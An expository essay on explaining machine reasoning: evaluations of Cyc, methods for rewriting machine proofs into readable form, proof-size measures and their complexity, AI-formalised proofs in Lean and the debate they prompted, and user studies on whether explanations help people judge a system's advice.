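The best-known recent criticism of Cyc is Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc*, which puts the project's cost at $200 million. It first appeared on the blog Yuxi on the Wired, and other sites have since copied or quoted it. Liu finds no evidence that the system has general intelligence and says that Cycorp's "secrecy and insularity" made matters worse. Liu also argues that all of Cyc's known commercial uses rely on standard methods that companies such as Oracle and IBM offer too. This last point matters less for explanation, because ordinary expert systems can also explain their answers.

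In April 2025, a reader responding to the essay recalled a story Lenat had told in a television documentary. Cyc's knowledge base implied that an electric shaver in someone's hand was in some sense part of that person, and that people have no electrical parts. Cyc therefore asked whether Fred was still a person while he was shaving. The question is absurd, but it is short, and any reader can tell roughly which assumption is wrong.

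In *Evaluating CYC* (2016), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University (not the Davis who worked on MYCIN), explained why outsiders found Cyc so hard to judge. He noted that, unlike a translation program, Cyc has no single task on which it can be measured. People wrote its assertions by hand, so nearly all of them are presumably true. Judging Cyc therefore means finding what is missing, but nobody has a list of everything that common sense includes. Newcomers also struggle to use Cyc, so any evaluation would depend on help from Cycorp's staff. Davis called the number of published examples of its reasoning "astonishingly small".

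He did not conclude that Cyc was worthless. Its customers had funded it for 30 years, so they were presumably satisfied, but outsiders could not tell what that satisfaction meant without knowing how the customers used Cyc. The same is true of the Cleveland researchers' satisfaction with their rationales. The Halo exam remains unusual because outsiders graded Cyc's explanations and Cyc's developers published the marks.

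Davis proposed an independent evaluation by four or five experts, each giving several months over a couple of years. They would measure which common-sense questions Cyc could answer, inspect one or more subjects closely, and have talented non-experts, such as recent computer science graduates, try to learn the system. His plan did not test Cyc's explanations, but the evaluators could have done so by giving the non-experts a set of Cyc's answers, some wrong, and counting how many errors they caught with and without the explanations.

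## Why machine proofs are hard to read and how they are rewritten

Some of Cyc's explanations in the Halo exam ran to more than 16 pages, but a machine proof can be awkward to read even if it has only three steps. Suppose a hospital's knowledge base contains one fact and two rules:

- Ana is a nurse at the hospital.
- The hospital's nurses are its employees.
- The hospital's employees must be vaccinated.

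It follows that Ana must be vaccinated. How easy this is to see depends on how the proof is set out.

### One argument in three forms

Many automatic theorem provers use resolution, an inference rule that suits computers well. The prover rewrites each rule as a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true, so "nurses are employees" becomes "x is not a nurse, or x is an employee". The proof then works by contradiction, like the one that the parent was smiling. In each resolution step, the prover takes two lists, one containing a statement and the other its negation, cancels that pair and joins whatever is left. If nothing is left, it has reached a contradiction. For Ana, this takes three steps after the assumption:

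1. Ana need not be vaccinated. (assumption)
2. Ana is not an employee. (line 1 and the rule about employees)
3. Ana is not a nurse. (line 2 and the rule about nurses)
4. Contradiction. (line 3 and the fact that Ana is a nurse)

Natural deduction, which the logician Gerhard Gentzen introduced in the 1930s, is closer to how people argue. It needs four steps:

1. If Ana is a nurse, she is an employee. (the rule about nurses, with Ana filled in)
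2. Ana is an employee. (line 1 and the fact that she is a nurse, by *modus ponens*)
3. If Ana is an employee, she must be vaccinated. (the rule about employees, with Ana filled in)
4. Ana must be vaccinated. (lines 2 and 3, by *modus ponens*)

A colleague would just say, "Ana must be vaccinated because she's a nurse here, and all hospital employees must be."

The resolution proof is hard to read mainly because it is indirect. Its first three lines are all false, and a reader who forgets the assumption may take them for claims about Ana. Natural deduction avoids this, but it fills in a rule and applies it in separate steps, while resolution does both in one. Two of the four lines in the natural deduction proof only repeat a rule with Ana's name in it.

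The English sentence also omits the premise that nurses are employees, which seems too obvious to state. Omitting it is usually the right choice, but if Ana works for an agency and only does shifts at the hospital, the omitted premise is the false one, and nothing in the sentence would prompt the reader to question it.

None of the three versions explains why employees must be vaccinated, which is presumably to protect patients. A program can make a proof direct, enlarge its steps and drop obvious ones using little more than the proof and some idea of the reader. But it has to get a rule's purpose from another source, as Clancey found with MYCIN's tetracycline rule.

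### Turning a proof into prose

*Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports that even mathematicians and specialists in theorem proving can find a machine's proof hard to interpret, and it traces attempts to simplify such proofs back to the 1970s. A common starting point is to convert a resolution proof into natural deduction. In Ana's case, a program can read the resolution proof backwards and reverse each step, so that "not an employee, so not a nurse" becomes "a nurse, so an employee". Other proofs are harder to convert because, when a list has several alternatives, the new proof may have to handle each one as a separate case.

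In 1976 Daniel Chester described EXPOUND, a program that translated natural deduction proofs into English. It put the lines of a proof in an order that suited prose, then translated them with templates. Readers don't need to know logical notation to read the result, but it is about as long as the proof, so Ana's case would still take about four sentences.

Xiaorong Huang's PROVERB system (1994) enlarged the steps before writing any English. It regrouped them so that each new step applied a definition or theorem the reader would recognise, which Huang called the assertion level. Suppose a mathematician knows that the set *U* is a subset of *F* and that *a* is a member of *U*. It obviously follows that *a* is a member of *F*, but natural deduction takes six steps to get there from the definition of a subset:

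1. Fill in *U* as the smaller set in the definition.
2. Fill in *F* as the larger set. The definition now says that *U* is a subset of *F* if and only if every member of *U* is a member of *F*.
3. Keep only the half that is needed: if *U* is a subset of *F*, then every member of *U* is a member of *F*.
4. Conclude by *modus ponens* that every member of *U* is a member of *F*.
5. Fill in *a*: if *a* is a member of *U*, then *a* is a member of *F*.
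6. Conclude by *modus ponens* that *a* is a member of *F*.

At the assertion level, this takes one step, which concludes that *a* is a member of *F* by the definition of a subset. Ana's proof shrinks from four steps to two. The first concludes that she is an employee because the hospital's nurses are employees, and the second that she must be vaccinated because the hospital's employees must be. This is slightly longer than the colleague's sentence, but it keeps the premise that an agency nurse would need to challenge.

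Larger steps also help with arithmetic, which took up much of Cyc's chemistry explanations. Borgwardt's July 2026 lecture in Lisbon, *Explaining Description Logic Reasoning*, includes a proof that combines 2*x* + 3*y* = 5 and −12*y* = −9 into 4*x* − 6*y* = 1 in one step. The step is labelled [2, 1], which means twice the first equation plus once the second. A reader can check the result from that label, without a separate justification for each multiplication and addition.

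Sometimes a step needs to be smaller. Blom and colleagues describe a method by Helmut Horacek that adjusts the step size in both directions:

1. Translate the proof into a form of logic closer to human reasoning.
2. Shrink it to its essential arguments, taking into account what the user knows.
3. Expand any step that relies on a pattern of reasoning people find difficult.
4. Leave out trivial premises and steps, and axioms the reader can infer from the context.
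5. Reorganise what remains into a coherent argument.

The third stage might apply if the knowledge base stated that Ben need not be vaccinated and somebody asked whether he was a nurse. The answer is no, but the proof uses both rules in reverse, which most people find harder than using them forwards.

Another approach is to split a long explanation into independent pieces. Deborah McGuinness did this in her doctoral thesis for CLASSIC, a system based on description logic. Description logic is a family of formal languages for defining classes and the relations between them. Suppose the hospital defines a ward nurse as an employee who has a nursing licence and must be vaccinated. To explain why Ana is a ward nurse, the system can separately explain why she is an employee, why she has a licence and why she must be vaccinated. A user who only doubts the licence can ignore the other two explanations.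 *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments* (Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues, 2020) describes the thesis as probably the first work on explaining description logic, and reports that McGuinness also pruned unimportant parts of proofs.

A program that shortens proofs needs a rule for when to stop. Blom and colleagues' system explains conclusions about ships, for example that a vessel was fishing illegally, and removes information in layers. They require that the user can still reach the conclusion from each shorter version. Read strictly, this would forbid removing any premise the proof needs, but they also let the system remove common knowledge, assuming the user will supply it. Whether a version meets the requirement therefore depends on what the user knows as well as on the logic.

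### Showing only the premises

Tools for ontologies, which are knowledge bases that define the terms of a field such as medicine, often show a minimal axiom set instead of proof steps. This is a set of statements that entails the conclusion but would no longer do so if any one of them were removed. In Ana's case, the set contains the fact and the two rules, and adding a million unrelated statements to the knowledge base would not change it. The set is very useful to a knowledge engineer who has found a wrong conclusion, because at least one of its statements must be false.

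A conclusion may have more than one minimal axiom set, as John's eligibility would if he also had a pension. In the worst case, the number of sets grows exponentially with the size of the ontology. A program can find one set quickly in a simple description logic, but Alrabbaa and colleagues note that even there, checking whether any set has at most *n* axioms is much harder.

The approach assumes that the reader can see how the conclusion follows once the irrelevant statements are gone. This is reasonable for three statements about Ana, but in one comparison that Borgwardt presents, the sets had 10.7 statements on average and as many as 25. A reader would have to work out which statements to combine first and what follows from each combination, which a proof would show. Borgwardt concludes that minimal axiom sets are often enough, but that complex reasoning and novice users may require a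 proof.

### Choosing between proofs

A reasoning program can often prove the same conclusion in several ways, so somebody has to decide which proof to show. Alrabbaa and colleagues represent the possible steps as a hypergraph, in which each point is a statement and each connection is an inference step. An inference usually has several premises, and a hypergraph can connect all of them to one conclusion, whereas an ordinary graph connects points only in pairs.

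The full hypergraph contains all the steps the program could use. A proof is a part of it that starts from statements in the knowledge base, ends at the conclusion and never goes round in a circle. The researchers then compare proofs using measures such as these:

- **Size** is the number of statements in the proof, counting each one once.
- **Tree size** is the number of statements if the proof has to derive a statement again every time it uses it.
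- **Depth** is the number of steps on the longest path from a starting statement to the conclusion.

These measures can give different results. Suppose the hospital allows Ana to work on a ward if she has safety training and insurance. All employees have both. Ana is also on the insurer's list, which includes only people with insurance. There are two obvious proofs that she may work on the ward. Both show that she is an employee because she is a nurse, and that she therefore has safety training. One then shows that she has insurance because she is an employee, and the other because she is on the insurer's list.

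| Measure | Insurance because she is an employee | Insurance because she is on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 9 | 10 |
| Tree size | 12 | 10 |
| Depth | 3 | 3 |

The proof through employment has five starting statements and four derived ones. It uses "Ana is an employee" twice, so tree size counts that statement and its two premises twice. The proof through the list has one more starting statement but doesn't reuse anything. The employment proof is therefore better by size, the list proof is better by tree size, and the two are equal in depth.

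Neither preference is clearly wrong. Someone reading a numbered list can look back at the line about employment, so using it twice adds nothing to read. In a tree diagram, the same lines would appear on two branches. An auditor might choose for a different reason, because the proof through the list depends on an extra record that somebody could have entered incorrectly.

### Why the smallest proof can be hard to find

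Minimising tree size is easier than minimising size because the program can choose the best derivation of each statement separately. A derivation's tree size is one plus the tree sizes of its premises, wherever it appears. The program starts from the facts and rules and works upwards, at each step settling the remaining statement whose derivation has the smallest tree size. This is a version of Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route on a map. "Ana has insurance" has a tree size of three through the list and five through employment, so the program chooses the list and never has to change that choice.

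That choice would be a mistake if the program were minimising size. The proof already uses "Ana is an employee" to show that she has safety training, so going through employment adds only two new statements, while the list adds three. The best way to derive one statement depends on what else the proof contains, so the program may have to compare combinations of derivations. With 30 statements that each have two possible derivations, there are 2³⁰ combinations, or more than a billion.

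Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. Problems in P can be solved reasonably quickly. For NP-complete problems, a program can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The classes PSpace, ExpTime and NExpTime are thought to be harder still, in that order. The table gives the complexity of deciding whether there is a proof below a given limit, based on Borgwardt's lecture and *Finding Good Proofs for Description Logic Entailments Using Recursive Quality Measures* (Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues, 2021).

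| Measure | Simple logic | Expressive logic, modest limit | Expressive logic, very large limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | NP | NP | NExpTime |
| Tree size | P | NP | PSpace |
| Depth | P | PSpace | ExpTime |

In an expressive logic, the hypergraph of possible steps can be exponentially larger than the knowledge base. Finding a proof within a modest limit is then harder when the limit is on depth than when it is on tree size, because a shallow proof can still be enormous. If every step has two premises, a proof of depth 20 can have over a million starting statements.

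These are worst cases. Borgwardt reports that in a collection of proofs from real ontologies, the proof with the smallest size also had the smallest tree size. For ontologies like these, a program can use the faster method and get the same proof. Conflicts like the one about Ana's insurance are possible but may be uncommon.

The kind of step can also matter. Alrabbaa and colleagues also built proofs by "forgetting", which removes one term at a time from the premises while preserving what they imply about everything else. If the program forgets "employee" in the original example, the two rules become one, that the hospital's nurses must be vaccinated, and the conclusion about Ana follows in one more step. On realistic ontologies, such proofs often scored better on several measures than proofs from ELK, a widely used reasoner with a fixed set of small inference rules.

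### Can a measure capture understanding?

If a program could use steps of any size, the best proof by all three measures would often go straight from a minimal axiom set to the conclusion, with a depth of one and no intermediate statements. This is a good explanation for Ana, but if a conclusion depends on 25 statements, such a proof would still score well while leaving readers to work out all the intermediate reasoning themselves. Size and depth are therefore useful for comparing proofs only if their steps are about equally difficult.

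Researchers have tried to correct for this by estimating how hard each step is. Alrabbaa and colleagues counted proof steps and also applied an existing difficulty measure to each one. A difficult argument packed into one large step then no longer scores as easy, but the score is still the same for every reader. A hospital administrator and a logician would find different steps hard, and both would find a proof about nurses easier than one with the same structure about "A", "B" and "C".

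Of these measures, depth has the best psychological justification. Alrabbaa and colleagues suggest that it reflects how much of a proof a reader has to keep in memory at once. But a reader may prefer one of the two proofs about Ana's insurance even though they have the same depth. None of the measures accounts for whether a proof gives reasons for its rules. Adding that vaccination protects patients would worsen the vaccination proof's score, even though this might be the only thing the reader wanted to know.

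A measure can help a program avoid needlessly long proofs, but it can't establish that anyone will understand the proof the program chooses. Borgwardt's lecture summarizes research on users, some of which tested how well people handled different forms of proof. People tended to prefer proofs that were shorter, tree-shaped and interactive, but preferences were subjective. Borgwardt concludes that formal explanations are "mainly useful for experts" and can take a long time to compute, and lists explaining description logics to laypeople as future work.

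Evee, a current set of extensions for the ontology editor Protégé, offers proofs and can also explain why a conclusion does not follow. It can suggest missing statements, much as WhyNot did for Cyc, or construct a counterexample, a situation in which every statement in the ontology is true and the expected conclusion is false. One of Borgwardt's counterexamples shows why an ontology does not classify neuromyelitis optica, a disease of the nervous system, as a form of multiple sclerosis. Selecting what to show is evidently a problem for counterexamples as well as proofs, since the full diagram of this one has so many connections that a second version shows only the relevant part.

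### Proofs that settle the truth without explaining it

A mathematical proof can now be entirely reliable yet far too long for anyone to read. On October 26, 2026, the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, and the theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of every finite group. About 100 mathematicians produced the original proof, which filled roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

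Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The result has 43.1 million lines, which would take more than 16 months to read at one line per second without stopping. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports 2.05 million declarations. The average declaration is therefore about 21 lines long. Many may be short enough to read individually, but nobody could follow the argument by reading them all.

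Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, verified every step, so the theorem no longer depends on anyone having read the 15,000 pages correctly. Translating those pages also uncovered 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, along with many minor errors. In the most serious case, a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem had a flaw, and Axiom's proof took a different route. This helps specialists by identifying where the old argument was weak, but it does not give them a simpler account of why the list of groups is complete.

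The classification started with a human proof. OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is a clearer case of a proof that establishes a result without explaining it. OpenAI published solutions that "blow up", or become infinite, in finite time, with one proof in ordinary language and another in Lean. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that there now seems to be little doubt about the result, although the ordinary-language proof is "mostly incomprehensible". The Lean proof convinced people that the result was correct.

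Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses a later OpenAI release of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, all without Lean code. But Avigad and colleagues found that many of the written proofs in the release differed from their Lean versions in subtle or significant ways. As with SRI's chemistry explanations, the reader may therefore be following an argument that the system did not check.

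Rewriting a machine proof for people can also take more work than starting again. Avigad and colleagues describe a team that was formalising a theorem about packing spheres in eight dimensions. Before the team finished, a company produced an AI-generated formalisation. The team tried to clean up the generated code, then decided it was easier to discard it and write a better version, still with help from AI. Mathematicians did not seriously doubt this theorem or Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic's model Claude verified in 13 million lines. The value of formalising them therefore had to come from what mathematicians could do with the result, such as generalising it or connecting it to other subjects.

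One remedy is to link the formal proof to a text that people can already read. The Stacks Project is a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a version with about 16 million lines of code, in which permanent tags link every declaration to the passage it formalizes. Readers can consult the text for an explanation and rely on Lean for correctness. This works because mathematicians spent two decades writing the text, and the Navier–Stokes proof has no equivalent yet.

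### Is understanding the point of a proof?

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other Fields medallists argue that companies are harming mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, mathematicians followed a solution to a famous problem with years of talks, discussion and simplification, ideally ending in a textbook that students could read. On this view, mathematicians have long made one another's proofs easier to understand, as PROVERB tried to do for machine proofs. The medallists fear that solutions will now arrive too quickly for this work to keep up.

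The view is not new. Collas (2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that what mathematicians produce is "human understanding".

Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum of attitudes, from mathematicians who want to solve problems and value understanding mainly as a means to that end, to those who value solutions mainly because they lead to understanding. He thinks mathematics has benefited from both attitudes and does not want to call either wrong. A checked but unreadable proof would give mathematicians who mainly want solutions the answer they wanted, but not the methods they would need for the next problem.

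Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two further replies. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters but asks why anyone should assume AI will become extremely good at proving theorems without becoming good at explaining them. The incomprehensible Navier–Stokes text shows that AI systems so far have not always had both abilities, but it is weak evidence about later ones, especially if developers start to reward clear explanations as well as correct proofs.

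Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians have always been selective about what they understand. They routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not fully understood, so he sees formally verified machine proofs as an addition to their tools. This is a good argument for mathematicians who only need to know that a theorem is true so they can build on it. It is less persuasive for those who want to adapt the proof's method to a new problem, since they need to know which ideas made the proof work.

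Nguyen's argument also does not apply easily to systems like Cyc. Checking the steps of a mathematical proof settles whether the theorem is true, because the proof starts from axioms and definitions that mathematicians have agreed on. Proofs in a knowledge base start from claims about the world, some of which are wrong. A proof checker would accept the vaccination proof even if Ana worked for an agency, and only someone who can read the premises and knows the hospital would catch the mistake.

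## What experiments with users show

A reader could misunderstand even a proof as short as the one about Ana, or believe it when one of its premises is false. Researchers can only find out how often this happens by testing readers. When they report that explanations "help", they may mean any of four outcomes, which a benefits officer using the system that judged John and Mary can illustrate:

- Understanding: the officer can say which facts and rules led to the answer.
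- Acceptance: the officer agrees with the answer.
- Better decisions: the officer decides more cases correctly with explanations than without them.
- Appropriate reliance: the officer follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong.

The system wrongly found Mary eligible because of a faulty rule. An officer could understand that answer perfectly and still wrongly accept it. An officer's decisions can also improve without their judgement improving. Suppose the system is right about 90 applicants in 100, and the officer alone would be right about 80. An officer who starts accepting every answer gets ten more cases right but no longer catches any of the system's ten mistakes.

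Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, similarly distinguished how people use explanations, what they learn from them, how they perceive the system and what they decide. Other researchers have often failed to separate such outcomes. Lacave and Díez, for example, say explanations help users both to accept right advice and to reject wrong advice, but the experiments support the first claim much better than the second.

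### What physicians said they wanted

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, report a survey of 146 physicians. It is apparently the same Stanford survey that MYCIN's builders described as covering 200. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing. The other 61 were Stanford faculty and local physicians, out of 149 who received the questionnaire. Respondents rated 15 statements about what a consultation system should do, on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The table gives eight of the average ratings.

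| The system should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| display common sense | 0.75 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
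| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

Explanation ranked first of the 15. It scored more than twice as high as reasoning like a physician, which mildly supports Wick and Thompson's view that an explanation need not follow the steps the program took to reach its answer.

The questionnaire ratings don't establish Teach and Shortliffe's conclusion that physicians will reject a system that gives advice dogmatically, even if its diagnoses are impressively accurate. A physician who disagrees that a system should never make a mistake may only be acknowledging that human consultants make mistakes too. The questionnaire did not include a choice between a system that explained itself and a more accurate one that did not.

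The sample was also unusual, because more than half of the physicians had signed up for a course on the subject and only 41% of the others replied. Teach and Shortliffe saw no reason to expect a national survey to differ much, but admitted in a footnote that they could not generalise with certainty. The survey measured only what physicians said they wanted, since nobody used a system to treat a patient as part of it.

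### Which explanations persuade

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995), twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system in a laboratory. The system offered three types of explanation: a trace of its reasoning, a justification for it, and an account of its strategy. Explanations made the conclusions more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most.

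The auditors evidently found reasons more convincing than a list of steps, which fits Clancey's complaint that MYCIN's rules lacked the reasons behind them. But the experiment had only 20 participants, so it is weak evidence of how much more convincing reasons are. The system was also simulated, so the result does not show that a real one could produce justifications as good.

Ye and Johnson expect their findings to apply in other fields where decisions are important, depend on judgement and are hard to verify. In such fields, it is also hard to tell whether greater acceptance is an improvement. If an explanation makes an auditor more confident in a conclusion that nobody can readily check, the added confidence may be helpful or harmful.

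*Explanations from intelligent systems* (Gregor and Benbasat, 1999) reviews experiments, mostly with knowledge-based systems, on when users want explanations. It identifies three main occasions: when something in the output seems wrong, when users want to learn, and when they lack a particular piece of knowledge they need to take part in solving the problem. People will not use explanations that take too much effort to get. The paper therefore recommends showing explanations automatically if this is unobtrusive, or linking to them from the text, and tailoring them to the case at hand.

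If users ask for reasons only when an answer looks wrong, drill-down will not help them catch wrong answers that look right. An officer who expected Mary to qualify, for example, would have little reason to open the explanation that contains the faulty rule. Showing the explanation automatically would put the rule on the screen, but the officer would still have to read it critically.

Gregor and Benbasat also report that well-designed explanations have improved users' performance and learning, not only their opinion of the system. But users can perform better overall without getting better at spotting wrong answers, like the officer who got more cases right by accepting everything.

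### Do people understand logical proofs?

Ontology researchers have tested understanding more directly. Horridge and colleagues worked on helping people read minimal axiom sets, and Nguyen and colleagues worked on predicting which inferences people would understand. Both groups dealt with the difficulty of the logic, but wording also matters. In an experiment by Kuhn, people understood statements in a restricted form of English significantly better than the same kind of statements in a notation with keywords such as "SubTypeOf".

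Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, in *In the Head of the Beholder* (2022), cite Kuhn's result and report four studies of their own, mainly about how to display a proof. They expected the display that worked best for a person to depend on that person's experience or ability in logic.

In the first study, 16 university students who knew some logic worked through four medical proofs, one of which led to the odd conclusion that amputating a finger is also amputating the whole hand. Each student saw one proof as a short text, one as a long text, one as a short tree diagram and one as a long tree diagram. The students rated the short versions as easier, and on average ranked the short tree as the easiest to understand and the long text as the hardest. Their experience with logic made no detectable difference.

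Some students immediately spotted the statement that made no sense, without looking at the proof. The researchers wanted to know whether people could follow the steps, so they used made-up words in later studies. A typical statement was "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes." Nobody can tell whether this is true, so those studies measured only how well people follow an argument. Someone checking a real knowledge base also has to notice false premises, and the students' behaviour suggests that familiar words make this easier.

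The second study, with 101 people, showed that a standard test of cognitive ability predicted how well people handled logical tasks. The third, with 173 people, used that test in a comparison of trees and texts, each in a fixed and an interactive version. In the interactive tree, readers started with the conclusion and clicked to reveal the statements that supported it, which is close to the drill-down that Cyc offered its users.

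Participants tended to rank trees above texts, but no display led to significantly better answers, even when the researchers analysed people with high and low ability separately. The average score was only 2.36 out of 12, so the questions may have been too hard to reveal a difference. The result is weak evidence that the display doesn't matter, but it does show that people's preferences are a poor guide to their performance.

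For the last study, the researchers simplified the proofs and replaced the made-up words with letters. They gave 108 people the proofs as either trees or texts. The average score was 2.30 out of 6. The ability test no longer predicted performance, so the researchers did not compare the displays across ability levels. They suspected that many people recruited online had hurried, since everyone was paid the same amount.

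None of the four studies compared a full proof with its premises alone. Alrabbaa and colleagues expected this comparison to show a larger effect and left it for future work. The comparison is important for ontology tools that show only a minimal axiom set.

### Letting readers change the example

Interaction may help more if readers can test an argument as well as expand its steps. In *Explorable Proofs*, Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026) linked written mathematical proofs to versions in Lean. One example is the theorem that *x*² − 1 is never prime if *x* is a whole number greater than 2. Readers can choose *x* with a slider, see every step worked out for that number, and click a statement to see which earlier steps it depends on.

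Setting *x* to 2 breaks the theorem's condition, and the display marks the statements that fail. In this case *x*² − 1 is 3, which is prime. The factorization (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1) no longer splits the number into smaller factors because *x* − 1 is 1. A reader can see why the theorem needs its condition, which may not be obvious from reading a correct proof from top to bottom.

In a test with 16 people, those using the explorable version answered more comprehension questions correctly, and in more detail, than those who had the written proof and a chatbot. An instructor also preferred the first group's descriptions of the proof. The comparison was demanding because the second group also had a source of help in the chatbot. But the sample was small, and the method currently handles only fairly simple theorems about numbers.

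Alcock and Wilkinson's earlier "e-Proofs" project used video and visual annotations to show how the statements in a proof depend on one another. Kambhamettu and colleagues report that students liked the e-Proofs but that their measured comprehension did not improve.

A rule-based system could offer something similar to the slider. An officer could mark John as unavailable for work and see that "John is unemployed" no longer follows. Changing Mary's contributions would reveal more, because with the faulty rule in place she would remain eligible whether or not she had paid any. That should alert an officer who knows that the benefit depends on contributions.

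### Which steps readers want to keep

Blom and colleagues did test their layered summaries of proofs on people, with examples about ships and the weather. Their system can shorten a proof in three ways:

1. It removes purely logical steps, such as joining two statements with "and", and facts that only repeat what a user has told it.
2. It removes the rules that connect the premises to each conclusion.
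3. It removes background knowledge.

The researchers recruited 123 people online and kept the answers of 111. Each person played the role of an analyst and compared six pairs of explanations. In each pair, one explanation was shorter than the other. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate both explanations on five statements, including whether they understood the prediction and whether the explanation was complete and trustworthy.

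People generally rated the longer version higher, but their preference depended on what the shorter one left out. About 65% of those who compared a full proof with a version that lacked only the purely logical steps said the full one added no helpful information. Participants found background knowledge useful in some cases, such as an explanation of how humidity contributes to asthma attacks during thunderstorms. In a heatwave example, however, they saw no need for the statement that 35 degrees is more than 24 and 25.

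Participants were more likely to notice when rules were missing. One called the explanation "disjointed" when it left out the rules linking the weather conditions to fog. Five people with a defence background also took part, and one of them pointed out that activities can meet the technical definition of illegal fishing without involving any fish. The conclusion made little sense without that definition.

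This helps explain why the students in the first ontology study preferred short proofs while Blom and colleagues' participants often preferred longer ones. The students' short proofs left out or merged easy reasoning steps, and Blom and colleagues' participants did not want those steps either. Both results fit the Halo professors' complaints that arithmetic obscured the chemistry. A program can safely remove many logical steps, but it should be more careful about removing rules that belong to the subject.

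However, these ratings do not measure understanding, because someone can agree with "I understand why the prediction has been made" and be wrong. Blom and colleagues acknowledge that they studied preferences, not whether the explanations helped anyone make a decision. Five defence experts are too few to show how experts differ from the public. Borgwardt reports that in a usability study of the ontology tool Evee, the explanation methods people preferred also varied with the user and the task.

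### Finding a mistake in the steps

A reader who understands an argument should be able to find a faulty step in it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 125 people and school mathematics problems. One problem was to find the area of a bathroom ten 6-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The correct steps are to convert the sides to 5 and 10 feet and multiply them to get 50 square feet.

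Each participant checked ten worked solutions in one of four formats, and had to identify the wrong step in any solution they judged incorrect. The three interactive formats used colour to track each quantity and showed a summary of the problem beside the solution. One showed the steps as text, one as lines resembling program code, and one as a diagram with arrows linking each result to the values it came from.

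| Format | Errors detected | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 60 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 60 seconds |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats significantly improved performance. This result seems to conflict with the ontology studies, where interaction made no measurable difference. One likely reason is that the tasks differed in difficulty. People could already find most of the mistakes in plain text, and the problems were about familiar things like tiles.

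The experiment can't show which feature helped, since the interactive formats shared several. It also tested people under favourable conditions. They knew they were looking for mistakes, the solutions had only four to seven steps, and 450 of the 500 solutions in the collection were wrong. An officer whose system is nearly always right has much less reason to examine each step, and an argument in Cyc may have a hundred steps.

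### Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested how explanations affect decisions when people do not know in advance whether an answer is wrong, as in everyday use. The researchers asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced. All had experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but none were professional dealers. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, technical details and advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Three car experts decided the correct answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time.

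Half of the participants also saw a short explanation of the advice, written by the model. The bottom row of the table combines the first two rows, weighted by the shares of right and wrong advice.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Correct decisions overall | 62.4% | 65.4% |

Explanations improved decisions by about three percentage points, a statistically significant effect. The whole gain came from people following right advice more often. They rejected wrong advice slightly less often, although that drop was small enough to be due to chance. If an evaluation reported only the bottom row, readers might conclude that explanations had helped people judge the advice.

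Participants would have done better if they had always followed the advice, which was correct in 75% of cases. They overruled it in about 30% of cases, and in more than two-thirds of those cases the advice was correct. Making people more compliant improves the results with a system this accurate, but it would not protect them from a system that was often wrong.

Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two additional assessments, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the technical details. This increased the share of correct advice they followed from 69.8% to 74.7%, but reduced the share of wrong advice they rejected from 41.9% to 35.8%. Both changes were statistically significant. The additional assessments affected participants mainly when the two agreed. Participants treated agreement as a sign that the advice was correct, although the researchers had made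 the advice equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed.

How such a trade-off affects decisions depends on the system's accuracy. If a fraction *p* of the advice is right, following right advice becomes more common by *a* percentage points and rejecting wrong advice becomes less common by *b*, then:

change in correct decisions = *p* × *a* − (1 − *p*) × *b*

For the two assessments, *a* is 4.9 and *b* is 6.1. When 75% of the advice is right, the change is 0.75 × 4.9 − 0.25 × 6.1, a gain of about 2.2 points. If people behaved the same way but only half the advice were right, the change would be a loss of 0.6 points. The two effects cancel out at an accuracy of about 55%. People might behave differently with a less accurate system, so this is only an illustration of how the same display could be helpful in one system and harmful in another.

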